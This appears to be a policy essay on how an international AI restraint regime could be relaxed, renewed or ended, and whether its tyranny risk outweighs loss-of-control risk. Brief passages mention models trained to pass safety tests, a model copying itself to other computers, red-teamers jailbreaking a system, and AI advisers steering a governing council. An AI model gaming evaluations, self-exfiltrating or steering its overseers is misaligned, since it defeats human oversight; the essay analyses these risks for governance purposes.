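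A dishonest official who wanted to keep her job could claim that AI was still too dangerous, and one who had been paid by a company could claim that it was safe. Honest officials could also disagree by decades about when to lift the restraints, partly because they have different plans for the time. Carlsmith would use the time mainly for research on making AI safe, with AI systems doing much of the work, and thinks a few years could help a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would rather start by making some people more intelligent, so that those people could work out how to make AI safe. Carlsmith expects making people more intelligent to take more than a decade if it depends on changing human brains.

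### Conditions for lifting a ban

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest possible conditions for lifting it but leave the details open. The conditions include a safety research field with years of success behind it, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Amending the treaty would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place indefinitely. The other members could recommend changes at a review conference every three years, but the Executive Council could ignore their recommendations.

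A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. If Brazil left because it thought the ban had gone on too long, it would lose even the computers it had been allowed to use as a member.

A much shorter proposal, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, sets two conditions for lifting its proposed ban. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement does not set a numerical threshold for either condition or say who would decide whether it had been met. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents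 from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperformed people at everything. If that figure fell to 15 per cent, officials might disagree about whether scientists had reached a consensus. The answer would also depend on whether scientists employed by AI companies counted.

Public support is just as hard to define. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This shows that most Americans support a condition, but not what would convince them that it had been met. Chinese citizens couldn't safely campaign against their government's decision about whether the condition had been met.

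Older treaties offer little guidance on when to end a restraint regime. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most explain only how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke also warns that some people will want to manipulate any such condition. Companies will try to satisfy it whether or not they have reduced the danger, and others may try to keep the ban after AI has become safe.

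| Condition for relaxing the limits | Who would judge it | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Whoever decides which scientists count | Choose a panel whose views are already known |
| Public support | Whoever chooses the countries and the question | Ask a leading question |
| Several years without a serious AI incident | Investigators | Conceal an incident, or cause one |
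| Success in safety tests | Testers | Train the model to pass those tests |
| Creation of a joint global project | The states that have to join | Refuse to join |
| A fixed date | Nobody | Prepare for a race that starts the next day |

Test results depend on who does the testing and for how long, even though tests look like the most objective evidence. In one test Finke describes, people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. An agency that stopped after the earlier test would have thought the system much safer than it was.

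### Permission one step at a time

Carlsmith would prefer to relax the restraints one step at a time, somewhat like the responsible scaling policies of some AI companies, which set safety standards for each new level of capability. A regulator would permit a further step, often called "greenlighting", once developers had shown that it was safe, and the restraints would then apply to the next step. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that ends when somebody solves the problem. He also expects more governments to join a regime if its rules set out how they could eventually proceed.

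Deciding one step at a time lets officials learn from each step before allowing the next, but it also gives a corrupt official more opportunities to approve something wrongly. If the agency had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving each of ten steps, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 18 per cent. Small steps are safer only if officials can detect a mistake and reverse it before it does much harm, which is hard once a model has copied itself to other computers.

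The standards might also have to change. If secret projects were catching up with the law-abiding ones, Carlsmith thinks it could make sense to approve something riskier than before. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. This gives anyone who wants an early approval a reason to exaggerate what rivals are doing. In the late 1950s, American politicians and air force officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which helped justify building more missiles, although the United States was ahead. An AI agency should therefore get independent confirmation of a secret project before it lowers its standards, but this may be difficult if the evidence comes from spies who don't want to share it.

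### How to judge a safety case without spreading its secrets

Under a complete ban, there is little fear that foreign inspectors will leak a developer's secrets, but that fear returns as soon as the regime's members try to relax the ban. If the members shared all their methods instead of keeping them secret, they would have less reason to run separate projects and might merge them.

Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among their possible conditions for lifting the ban. Such a project would let members stop racing and spend more on safety. But Finke points out that it could become very powerful compared with any one member, so governments might be reluctant to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

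*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a single project could control its own progress. Its technical teams would have to present a safety case to a board at several checkpoints, such as after a model's initial training and before using it to speed up further research. The president could order a halt through a designated person inside the project. The board could read everything without giving secrets to a competitor. But its members would be judging a project whose success would strengthen their own institution, and there would be no rival laboratory to point out their mistakes.

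A regime could avoid a merger by raising the training limit for everybody at once. Finke envisages gradual increases. The council might raise the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP after studying the models that developers had already trained, without reading anyone's plans for new ones. This would leak much less information, but it would treat careful and careless developers alike. It would probably work better for small increases than for allowing a system unlike any before it.

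For larger steps, the agency could divide the evidence. The developer's own government would read the secret methods, and foreign evaluators would test the finished model's behaviour and use technical checks to confirm that it was the same model. Carlsmith thinks countries could share safety research more easily than the rest, so the foreign evaluators might read that part in full. Still, a government eager to win could approve a dangerous method and hide its doubts, and behavioural tests might miss the danger.

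The evaluators could also come from countries with no advanced AI projects. Engineers from Finland and Singapore, for example, could work inside the laboratory for three months, take no notes out and agree not to work for another developer for two years. They would have fewer reasons to leak than American or Chinese inspectors, though an intelligence service could still bribe or threaten them. The agency would have to pay them well to give up the best-paid part of their profession for two years, and they would still remember what they had read when the two years ended.

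None of these arrangements makes leaks impossible, so their value depends on how much a leak would help a rival. If limits on computation worked well, a stolen algorithm would be less useful because the thief would have few chips to run it on. The regime would therefore have a better chance of approving systems safely if it had already found most of the hidden chips.

### Blame for approving and blame for waiting

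Even with all the evidence, officials may decide badly because people punish some mistakes more than others. The classic example is drug regulation. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. President Kennedy rightly gave her a medal. But when a regulator delays a good drug, the patients who die usually don't know that it would have saved them. In 1974 the agency's head, Alexander Schmidt, said that Congress had held too many hearings on its drug approvals to count, but that he couldn't find one case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a new drug.

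Suppose a medical AI model would save 50,000 lives a year but might cause an accident that killed a million people, and another year of testing would remove the danger. If the release is delayed, 50,000 people will die whom the model would have saved, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is above 5 per cent. But the official deciding has her own career to think about. If success would improve her reputation by 1 and a disaster would damage it by 100, she will wait unless the chance is below about 1 per cent. When the chance is between 1 and 5 per cent, she will protect her reputation by waiting, even though releasing the model now would save more lives on average.

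Suppose the developer hints at a job worth 10 to her if the model succeeds. She will then approve it whenever the risk is below about 10 per cent, twice what the public should accept. Fear of blame and hope of reward push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to balance at 5 per cent.

Governments can create the same pressure without offering anyone a job. The US aviation regulator certified the 737 MAX airliner while Boeing was competing with Airbus, and it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The regulator had been too trusting before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. It then had good reason to be very careful, and it kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. An AI regulator would face even more pressure to approve, because a government might believe that delay would make it lose a war.

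The usual bias towards caution may also disappear when the danger is greatest. If the accident in the example would kill all eight billion people, waiting a year would be worthwhile if the chance of it were above about one in 160,000. But the most an official can lose professionally is her career, and nobody would be left to blame her. If she still approved anything with a risk below 1 per cent, she would be far too reckless. Fear of punishment is therefore most useful against accidents that people would survive. Superintelligence needs some other protection, such as a written limit on risk that officials are not allowed to exceed.

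How long to wait also depends on whose interests count. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, judged by the interests of people alive today, even an ideal slowdown should generally last no more than a few years, because many of them would die before safe superintelligence could help them. Bostrom thinks this holds even if the initial risk is 99 per cent, because the best length of delay depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay. A Director-General shouldn't decide alone whose interests count, and a citizens' assembly could reasonably advise on it.

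A better reward system would make the harm from delay as visible as the harm from approval. In 1988 people with AIDS surrounded the drug regulator's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments, and the regulator later introduced faster procedures. They could do this because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. An AI agency could have outsiders prepare a yearly estimate of the benefits lost through each refusal, and publish it. The estimates would be rough, and companies would try to inflate them, but without them officials would hear mostly from the most vocal groups.

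### Do temporary powers end?

Governments have often claimed special powers for emergencies. *This time is different?* reports that at least 137 countries declared a national state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Around 70 per cent of countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, according to *Contracting for Catastrophe*, and about 90 per cent did by 2000. Constitutions have also come to list more situations in which governments may use emergency powers.

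Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that more people died in natural disasters where constitutions gave governments more emergency powers, even though these powers are supposed to save lives. They used data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and accounted for how many people the disasters affected. They scored each constitution by what an emergency allowed the government to do, such as dissolving parliament, seizing property or censoring the press. Human rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

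Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. Rafael Trujillo, for example, used a hurricane to strengthen what became a long dictatorship in the Dominican Republic. But the study compares countries that differ in many ways, so it can't prove that the emergency powers caused the deaths. It also concerns floods and earthquakes, which end much sooner than the danger from AI would.

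Some governments ignore the rules altogether. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali's *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13 per cent) as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. After domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds, and where parliament had two chambers. Perhaps governments that expected the second chamber to refuse didn't ask for its approval. If so, requiring more approvals in an AI treaty could make some members more likely to bypass it.

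American emergencies show how a time limit can become a formality. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than 40 years later. Presidents can extend their own emergency powers just by issuing a notice. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end his emergency on the Mexican border.

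Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. It extended the deadline briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two. The government secretly used one of those two to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Most people learned about this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about it. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The remaining temporary provisions expired in March 2020 when lawmakers couldn't agree on a renewal, but investigators could keep using them in cases that had begun earlier.

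The expiry date eventually mattered because it forced a vote after the leak. It had achieved much less while the public didn't know what it was voting to continue. An AI agency seeking to renew its powers should have to report how often it had used each one and against whom, or the vote would be almost meaningless.

A sunset clause worked better with the independent counsels, special prosecutors who investigated senior American officials. Congress created them in 1978 under a law that needed renewal every five years. Republicans came to resent the investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and Democrats later resented the investigation of President Clinton. Congress let the law expire in 1999, when both parties had been targets of the power and neither expected to control it for long. Members of an AI council would have less reason to let a power lapse if they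 used it mainly against countries that had no seat on the council.

Governments can also end an emergency and keep some of its powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. It ended two years later, but only after parliament had put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. An AI treaty's sunset clause would need to cover the national laws that members had passed to implement the treaty, though no treaty could stop a parliament from passing them again.

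### When the treaty expires before the danger

Letting limits expire can also be dangerous. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the world's largest navies, allowed members to end it after 1936 with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and an arms race followed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, began in 2011 with a ten-year term. The two governments extended it once, for the maximum of five years, and it expired in February 2026, when both countries still had enough weapons to destroy each other.

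By contrast, members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995, after an initial term of 25 years. This avoided a dangerous lapse, but countries without nuclear weapons arguably gave up their best opportunity to demand faster disarmament from the five allowed to have them. Smaller members of an AI treaty would similarly have more influence if the great powers regularly needed their votes to renew it.

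Finke proposes a compromise in which the limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The members would then have to agree on those conditions. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A separate organisation would have time to learn how safety research progressed under the limits, and its staff wouldn't be judging the future of inspections they ran themselves. But a government that wanted the treaty to end could obstruct the talks for five years and then refuse an extension. Developers who expected the limits to expire could also spend the final year preparing for a race.

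A common suggestion for emergencies within a country is to require a larger majority for each renewal. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that extending a state of emergency should require the votes of 60 per cent of the legislature, then 70 and finally 80. South Africa's constitution requires 60 per cent for every extension after the first. Such thresholds make it hard for a governing party to keep emergency powers without the opposition's consent.

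The same rule could be disastrous for an AI ban. On the council of nine states described earlier, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of capture, captured members could block a renewal that needed a simple majority about 2 per cent of the time, and one that needed seven votes about 26 per cent of the time. Over five renewals, if the chances were independent each time, the risk of at least one wrongful expiry would be about 9 per cent under majority rule and 78 per cent under the seven-vote rule. If the United States and China were the only voters and decided by consensus, a sunset clause would let either country end the ban at any renewal, whereas the MIRI draft lets either keep it in force for ever.

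| Way of ending the powers | What it protects against | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Officials who keep powers by doing nothing | The hazard may remain |
| Renewal by a growing majority | A small group that wants to keep control | A minority can end a necessary ban |
| Review by a separate body | An agency that judges its own usefulness | Governments may choose a compliant body or ignore it |

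The regime could have different renewal rules for different powers. The power to search researchers' messages could expire every six months and need a larger majority for each renewal, because it is easy to abuse and the ban could survive for a while without it. A simple majority could renew the limit on large training runs. If a renewal failed, the limit could rise in steps instead of disappearing. If it tripled each year until the members reached a new agreement, it would rise from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, about what DeepSeek-V3 used. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, developers could then do the equivalent of nine times as much, so the members would have to settle their dispute fairly quickly.

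The reviewers' jobs should end on a fixed date whatever they recommend. Before they see the results, they should also have to say what evidence would change their minds, which would make it harder to invent a new objection, or a new excuse for approval, at each review.

Finally, a power can survive its legal end if the records and equipment behind it remain. Suppose the treaty expired but the agency kept its list of skilled researchers and the keys to working off-switches in chips around the world. Whoever held them could go on using them without a vote. The treaty should therefore specify who deletes the records and disables the switches, and engineers from several countries should watch them do it.

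## Is a badly run regime more dangerous than none?

The fair comparison is between a flawed regime and what would probably happen without one. A dictator who held the agency's list of researchers and its off-switches would be very hard to resist. But if governments refused to create the agency for this reason, a company or an army might build an AI system that nobody could control.

### Weighing two disasters

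Call the chance that humanity loses control of AI *m*₀ without a regime and *m*₁ with one. Call the chance of a lasting tyranny *c*₀ without a regime and *c*₁ with one. If losing control would do an amount of harm *D* and a lasting tyranny would do *L*, the expected harm is *m*₀*D* + *c*₀*L* without the regime and *m*₁*D* + *c*₁*L* with it. The regime is worth having when

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)*D* > (*c*₁ − *c*₀)*L*

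The left side is the harm the regime prevents by keeping AI under control, and the right side is the harm it adds by making tyranny more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regime would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 4 per cent but raise the chance of a lasting tyranny from 5 to 9 per cent. If each disaster would do 100 units of harm, the regime lowers the expected harm from 15 to 13 units. If tyranny would be twice as bad as losing control, the regime raises the expected harm from 20 to 22 units. The expected harm is the same with or without the regime if tyranny is one and a half times as bad.

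Unlike the regime in this example, a captured regime might fail at its job as well as abuse its power. If its leading members secretly continued their own projects, the chance of losing control might fall only from 10 to 9 per cent, while the chance of tyranny still rose by four percentage points. The regime would then be worth having only if tyranny were less than a quarter as bad as losing control. A pause could even make losing control more likely, if progress built up during it and then reached an unprepared world all at once.

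Governments might not weigh the two dangers this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a model to show that a moratorium is in a state's own interest when losing control of AI would be bad enough. But a leader who expected to run the regime might not see tyranny as a harm at all.

The formula also shows that the argument depends heavily on the present course. If *c*₀ is higher than *c*₁, the regime makes both disasters less likely, so nobody has to decide which is worse.

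### Tyranny without a regime

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work, might become a world government in practice. The project's leaders would decide whose orders the AI followed. If each AI then helped build a better one, the project might soon be far ahead of everyone else. It could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. Nobody could then force its leaders to give the power back, though they could choose to.

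This depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether one project can keep it to itself. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and accepts that competitors might soon catch up. It thinks a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's government could monitor it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories.

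Tyranny could also come more gradually. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that people who want to seize power usually need help from many others. Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, and workers can strike. A president with AI weapons that obeyed him instead of the law would need far fewer soldiers. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because citizens work and pay taxes. Governments would have less reason to look after them if AI companies provided most of the revenue.

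Hadshar describes a fictional scenario in which the US government places all the country's AI development under a secret nine-member council. One company gets only three seats, but it supplies the AI advisers the council relies on, and it gradually steers the important decisions. The same thing could happen to the council of a restraint regime. Hadshar considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very worrying, but far from certain. AI might turn out to be less powerful than she fears, and people who already have power would fight to keep it.

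Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the present course carries far more risk of authoritarian rule than their treaty does. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with very little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. Their treaty would prevent this and give governments time to decide how to share such power. They add that the treaty's controls have precedents, since the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

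Scher and colleagues' claim about tyranny fits awkwardly with their main argument. A superintelligence can make its owners all-powerful only if it obeys them, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to build one that does. If the chance of losing control were 90 per cent, the chance of a tyranny that depended on an obedient superintelligence would be at most 10 per cent. Anyone who believed the 90 per cent figure would already have a strong reason to want a regime. The claim about tyranny matters more to people who expect AI to obey its owners.

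A halt also prevents this kind of tyranny only while it lasts. If the regime eventually approved a joint project to build superintelligence, the project's leaders could become the world government that Forethought describes. Outsiders would find a joint project harder to restrain than a national one, because many of the countries that might have objected would be members. But Forethought thinks a joint project would be less likely to become an autocracy, because the other members could oppose a member government that became authoritarian. Any estimate of *c*₁ should account for what happens after the ban ends.

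Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run such a project. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. A restraint regime, however, needs China to stop too, so giving China a vote might lower the chance of losing control of AI but raise the chance of tyranny.

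### A world with no outside

Critics of strict chip controls think a regime would probably create more danger than it prevented. Whoever controlled the world's supply of computation would have enormous power, and democracy is already weakening in many countries. They think permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering.

The economist Bryan Caplan explains why a worldwide tyranny might last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that bad results did not bring down the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century. Stalin and Mao were secure while starving millions of people. Their systems softened after they died, because their successors were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth. Many senior officials had lost faith after seeing that people in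 freer countries were richer and happier.

A totalitarian country can cut itself off to keep its officials from seeing better ways of life abroad, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may become too weak to resist them. A world government would have no neighbours, so its officials would see no better way of life, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of countries didn't fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, but they can be used to estimate roughly how much risk a restraint regime might add. If a regime raised the chance of a single world state by ten percentage points, and the number of countries would otherwise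 have stayed the same, it would raise the chance of lasting tyranny by about 2.5 points. If it also cut the chance of losing control by six points, as in the earlier example, it would be worthwhile unless tyranny was more than 2.4 times as bad as losing control.

Countries under a restraint agency would keep their own taxes, schools and armies, so the agency would not be a world government in the ordinary sense. People in badly governed countries could still see better governed ones. Caplan would probably reply that a body with one task can acquire others. He warned that a global environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An AI agency might do the same if AI became part of most industries.

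Even under an agency that stuck to AI, no country could show that looser limits were safe if every country had to obey the same ones. Researchers who thought the rules unjust also couldn't escape them by moving abroad. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

One of the two main replies to Caplan is that stable totalitarianism would require several unlikely events. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, a totalitarian government would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then make its rule secure. If three such steps each had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of all three would be under 3 per cent. But a restraint regime could make the first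 steps easier, since anyone who seized it would already control inspectors and off-switches around the world.

In correspondence, Nick Bostrom suggested the other reply to Caplan, that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably start as a democracy, but that if it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left to put pressure on it. Bostrom had also suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, much as Forethought now argues. Caplan thought the secret would spread too quickly for this to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, which gives him some support, but six months could be enough if AI began to improve itself very fast.

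Carlsmith is unsure whether some forms of restraint would raise or lower the risk from concentrated power. A slowdown could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances and stop one government from seeking military supremacy. But it could also push all AI development into one project, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian governments. He doubts that supporters of a pause can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism because they think extinction is so much worse or that nobody could control a superintelligence anyway.

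### How likely is loss of control?

Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports estimates of 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize in physics, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Amodei's figure includes the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations and countries, so it combines some of *c*₀ with *m*₀.

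Suppose the regime would remove three-fifths of the risk of losing control of AI, however large that risk is, and add four percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If the original risk of losing control is 50 per cent, the regime is worthwhile unless tyranny is more than 7.5 times as bad as losing control. If the original risk is 1 per cent, the regime is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than about a seventh as bad. People who agree about how officials would behave could therefore still disagree about whether to give them this power, because they estimate the original risk differently.

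These estimates are opinions that nobody can test against past cases. Caplan warns that people who believe in a grave danger often accept great sacrifices to prevent it, and that many such dangers turned out to be less serious than they seemed. But failed predictions of extinction are weak evidence that the danger is overstated, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. Caplan accepts that if humanity were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

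Scher and colleagues argue that governments would never accept a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe outside AI. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong argument for doing something about AI but a weaker one for this particular regime, because the regime could help someone gain global power, a risk that nuclear safety precautions don't carry.

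### How much would overseers have to watch?

A regime that watches a few hundred buildings is much less useful to a tyrant than one that watches everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why watching everybody might one day be necessary. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

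His main example is an imaginary world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, so the police would have to find them before they acted. If even one country refused to look for them, people everywhere would be in danger.

Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually develop capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes greatly. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, governments can't reliably stop every dangerous individual, no global body can reliably make countries cooperate on the gravest problems, and some people would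 cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He considers the hypothesis unproven, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

To show what intensive policing might look like, he describes a world where everyone must wear a device with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person each year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

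Training advanced AI still takes thousands of expensive chips, so inspectors can watch data centres instead of living rooms, as they would have to with Bostrom's easy bomb. But this could change suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would mean lowering their limit on unmonitored chips from 16 H100s to about two.

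A government that puts off the regime because it fears surveillance could also end up with more of it. Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control how people used AI as well as how companies trained it.

Bostrom makes a related argument for building a surveillance system in advance, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could leave most of it unused. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler could switch it on. But he suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more reckless one in a crisis, and so lower the overall risk of tyranny. Designers could also make the system require approval from several independent parties for each use and release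 only the information an investigation needed.

A badly run regime could be more dangerous than none, depending on what governments would otherwise have built. If no crisis came, they would have taken on the regime's dangers for nothing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to such a crisis, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom, who proposed the hypothesis, doesn't claim that the benefits of stronger global governance outweigh the dangers. He says that a world government captured by a harmful ideology could end political progress, because it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. His argument adds a reason for stronger global powers, but how strong a reason depends on how likely his hypothesis is to be true.

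### Could people undo a tyranny?

Losing control of a superintelligence would probably be permanent, but people have overthrown many tyrants. Suppose a permanent tyranny would be twice as bad as losing control, while one that people eventually overthrew would be a tenth as bad. With the numbers in the first example, the regime would be worthwhile if the tyranny had less than about a 74 per cent chance of being permanent.

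Advanced AI could raise that chance. Caplan didn't expect better cameras alone to make totalitarian governments last longer, because a few thousand arrests a year were already enough to frighten the public. He thought the greater threat to these governments was a future leader who secretly doubted the system. Hadshar argues that AI could remove that threat, because a government run by AI systems might keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. Strikes and uprisings would also achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting.

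A restraint regime could make tyranny less permanent by preventing anyone from building such machines. Corrupt leaders would still need human officials, soldiers and workers, who could turn against them. The formula uses the same *L* for tyranny with or without the regime, but the two tyrannies might differ a great deal. If tyranny without the regime would be twice as bad as losing control, and tyranny under it only equally bad, the regime would lower the expected harm in the first example from 20 to 13. But if the leaders exempted their own AI projects, they could have the machines as well as worldwide powers of inspection, and tyranny under the regime might be worse. If it were twice as bad as losing control, and tyranny without the regime only equally bad, the regime would raise the expected harm from 15 to 22.

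Life under a permanent tyranny might also be less terrible than most people imagine. Hadshar notes that AI could produce enough wealth for rulers to make everyone comfortable while giving up little themselves, and that rulers who felt completely safe would have less reason to torture dissidents. She doesn't find this very reassuring, because some rulers are cruel out of spite or fanaticism. People who value political freedom for its own sake would still consider such a future a great loss, but many of them would prefer it to extinction.

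### Would a weaker regime be enough?

A regime could limit large training runs for a few years, which Carlsmith thinks is feasible, without trying to monitor every researcher. Such a regime would prevent less than a broader one, but its leaders would have less power to abuse.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that the weaker regime would cut the chance of losing control from 10 to 7 per cent and raise the chance of tyranny from 5 to 6 per cent. The table compares its expected harm with that of the stronger regime from the first example, counting the loss of control as 100 units of harm.

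| Choice | Tyranny half as bad as losing control | Equally bad | Twice as bad | Four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 12.5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Weaker regime | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |
| Stronger regime | 8.5 | 13 | 22 | 40 |

The weaker regime is better than the stronger one if tyranny is worse than losing control. It is also better than no regime as long as tyranny is less than three times as bad as losing control. It could therefore appeal to people who disagree about which disaster would be worse.

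Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they think it might be too short to make superintelligence safe. If it were too short, the weaker regime would only have postponed most of the danger, and the 7 per cent in the example would be too low. The weaker regime's limits would also have to cover more and more computers as algorithms improved.

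Members could start with the weaker version and a sunset clause, and add powers only if safety research was going badly. Carlsmith would like governments to be able to stop AI development before they know whether they will need to, and to keep reconsidering the downsides as they learn more. The danger is that officials who already had some powers would be the ones arguing for more. Before each addition, someone outside the agency should publish new estimates of both risks, because members that agreed to count chips might not accept the monitoring of researchers.
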